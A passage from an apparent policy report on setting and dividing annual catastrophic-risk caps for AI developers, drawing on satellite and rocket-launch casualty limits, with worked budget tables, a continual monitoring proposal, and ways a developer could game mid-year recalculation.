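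The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American commercial satellites, invited comments on casualty risk in a Federal Register (2020) notice. According to the FAA, current and prospective operators of large constellations preferred a limit per satellite, while other commenters preferred to assess the total risk. As of 2023, the FCC had not set a cumulative limit. In July 2026, the FCC's *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026) replaced its satellite licensing rules with a faster process based on companies' certifications and opened a further consultation that includes orbital debris. In 2023, the FAA proposed a rule on disposing of used rocket stages, but it withdrew the proposal in January 2026 (SatNews, 2026).

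An annual limit would also have been difficult to divide. The FAA asked whether the first applicants should get the allowance, whether all applicants in a year should split it, and whether a rolling average would work better. It also asked whether a satellite should count in the year of its launch or the year of its re-entry, which may be hard to predict. A developer planning six models in a year has a similar problem, because the last might have no allowance left if the first releases could use all of it.

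### An illustrative design for AI

The following design gives the invented developer an annual cap of 1 in 10,000 and divides it among hazards, each with its own unit. It uses the developer's year-two plans for 6 releases and 10<sup>13</sup> queries, and assumes a billion agent-hours. The shares are arbitrary and only illustrate the arithmetic.

| Part of the cap | Share, in millionths | Forecast for the year | Limit per unit |
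|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden flaws in new models | 30 | 6 releases | 5 × 10<sup>-6</sup> per release |
| Misuse | 40 | 10<sup>13</sup> queries | 4 × 10<sup>-18</sup> per query |
| Agents' mistakes | 10 | 10<sup>9</sup> agent-hours | 10<sup>-14</sup> per agent-hour |
| Theft of model weights | 10 | 1 year | 10<sup>-5</sup> per year |
| Reserve | 10 | – | – |
| Total | 100 | | |

The cap is the only fixed limit, and the others are targets that help the developer stay within it. A team preparing a release can compare its risk estimate with the target of 5 in a million without analysing the whole company. The team responsible for misuse safeguards can translate its per-query target into a maximum rate of dangerous answers.

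Adding the shares slightly overstates the total if one event, such as an attack with a stolen model, could fall under two of them, but the sum is still an upper bound. The table may also omit some risks, which is a more serious problem and one reason to keep a reserve.

### When usage passes the forecast

Suppose the developer expected to answer 5 trillion queries by the end of June but answered 8 trillion, each with exactly the target risk. It planned to have 20 in a million left of its misuse share of 40 in a million, but it has only 8 in a million left. The developer now expects 12 trillion more queries by the end of December. Without any change, these would add 48 in a million, bringing the year's total misuse risk to twice its share.

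The developer would probably do the first recalculation, because it has the records. An auditor or regulator should then be able to repeat it from the same data. They would need the number of queries and agent-hours in each deployment, the share of queries that seek restricted information, the share of those that the model answers, and any incidents or new test results.

The recalculation should update the estimated risk per query as well as the number of queries. If the extra 3 trillion queries came from agents doing harmless work and the number of misuse attempts matched the forecast, the developer might have used only the planned 20 in a million.

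If the risk per query did match the target, the developer would have several options. The table assumes that the other hazards are on track and that at least two of the six models are still unreleased.

| Option | Misuse allowance left, in millionths | Queries from July to December | Permitted risk per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original share | 8 | 12 trillion | 0.7 × 10<sup>-18</sup> |
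| Spend the reserve | 18 | 12 trillion | 1.5 × 10<sup>-18</sup> |
| Spend the reserve and postpone two releases | 28 | 12 trillion | 2.3 × 10<sup>-18</sup> |
| Spend the reserve and restrict use | 18 | 4.5 trillion | 4 × 10<sup>-18</sup> |

Even with the reserve, the developer would have to make the average query more than 60 percent safer or turn away more than 60 percent of the expected queries. Postponing two releases would reduce the required improvement to about 40 percent. The regulator could also raise the cap.

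An earlier check would have made the adjustment easier. Suppose the developer had answered 3 trillion queries by the end of March and had forecast 20 trillion for the year. With the reserve, the target for the remaining queries would have been 2.2 × 10<sup>-18</sup>, a reduction of 44 percent. After every flight, rocket operators have to resolve any inconsistencies between the flight data and the assumptions in their safety analysis before the vehicle flies again. An AI regulator could likewise require a recalculation before each new release.

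At these probabilities, six months without a catastrophe is almost no evidence of safety, so it shouldn't restore the developer's allowance. If each month without a catastrophe restored the full allowance, the annual cap would become a monthly one, and the developer could take up to twelve times as much risk a year.

### Continual risk budgets

*CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes a monitoring system that would update risk estimates continually instead of once or twice a year. It would observe an AI system's inputs and actions and intervene if the estimated risk gets too high. Training data, hardware and models would each have a separate risk budget, so low risk from one source couldn't offset excessive risk from another.

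Without access to the AI system's internals, the monitor predicts how the system will behave, compares the prediction with what happens, and uses the differences to infer which source has become riskier. It can then restrict or change the data, computing resources or models in use. The goal is to keep the probability of exceeding any of the three risk budgets below a small limit over a chosen number of future steps.

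The design assumes that the monitor can observe the interactions and intervene in the system, and that the underlying risks change more slowly than the interactions do. Banerjee and Raju prove that the method can keep risks within budget, but only if its estimates are well calibrated and a suitable intervention exists. Someone also has to define the harm and set the budgets. The monitor would not be able to observe a stolen model run by a thief.

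These budgets limit the level of risk at a given moment, whereas the allowance in the illustration runs down during the year. A system that stayed just below its budget for two years would therefore impose about twice as much risk as one that did so for one year. The length of the forecast also matters. If the monitor allowed a 1 percent chance of exceeding a budget each week, and the weeks were independent, the chance of exceeding one at least once in a year would be 41 percent. Exceeding a budget is not itself a catastrophe, but a regulator using CENTRY would still need an annual cap to control total risk.

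### Whether the estimates are good enough

One objection to the combined design is that it requires several numbers when developers can't reliably estimate even one. Nobody can measure a risk of 4 × 10<sup>-18</sup> per query, and dividing a cap into precise shares may make guesses look like measurements.

The Range Commanders Council acknowledges that estimates of rocket launch risk are also very uncertain, with 90 percent confidence intervals that can span several orders of magnitude. Its standard lets a launch range skip the uncertainty analysis if the estimated risk is below a third of the main limit on collective risk. That margin would be too small for AI, because if an estimate could be ten times too low, a developer whose estimate is just under a third of its cap might actually be at more than three times the cap.

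The combined design still has a weaker use as a check on consistency. Suppose the developer states that each new model has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of a hidden flaw that would lead to catastrophe, and promises to keep its total annual risk below 1 in 10,000. Six releases in a year at the first figure would add up to 3 in 10,000, so the first statement isn't enough to support the second. An outsider can see this without knowing the true risk. The test ranges' periodic review similarly checks whether their policy for single missions fits their annual limit.

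Consistent estimates can still be wrong. If every estimate were ten times too low, they could still add up, so agreement between the linked targets is weak evidence of safety. A conflict between the targets is a good reason to investigate. Koessler and colleagues' advice to let risk estimates inform decisions without determining them therefore applies to the linked targets too.

### Gaming the recalculation

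Recalculation also gives a developer new ways to manipulate the limit, for example by forecasting too little use. If the invented developer had correctly forecast 20 trillion queries, its target would have been 2 × 10<sup>-18</sup> per query from January, and it would have used 16 in a million by the end of June instead of the 32 in a million that the low forecast allowed. By July, millions of customers might depend on the service, which would put pressure on the regulator to raise the cap.

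The developer could also lower its estimate of the risk per query as soon as the allowance ran short. New safeguards or better data would justify some revisions, but a company that looks for such evidence only when its allowance is running out will tend to find it. Any risk limit can reward low estimates, as Koessler and colleagues warn, and recalculating mid-year strengthens that incentive.

A regulator could reduce these problems by setting the method, the data and the dates of recalculation in advance. It could require outside approval for any revision that lowers the estimated risk and make increases take effect immediately. It could also release the allowance in stages. If only 16 in a million had been available for misuse before July, the developer would have reached that limit after 4 trillion queries and would have had to recalculate months earlier.
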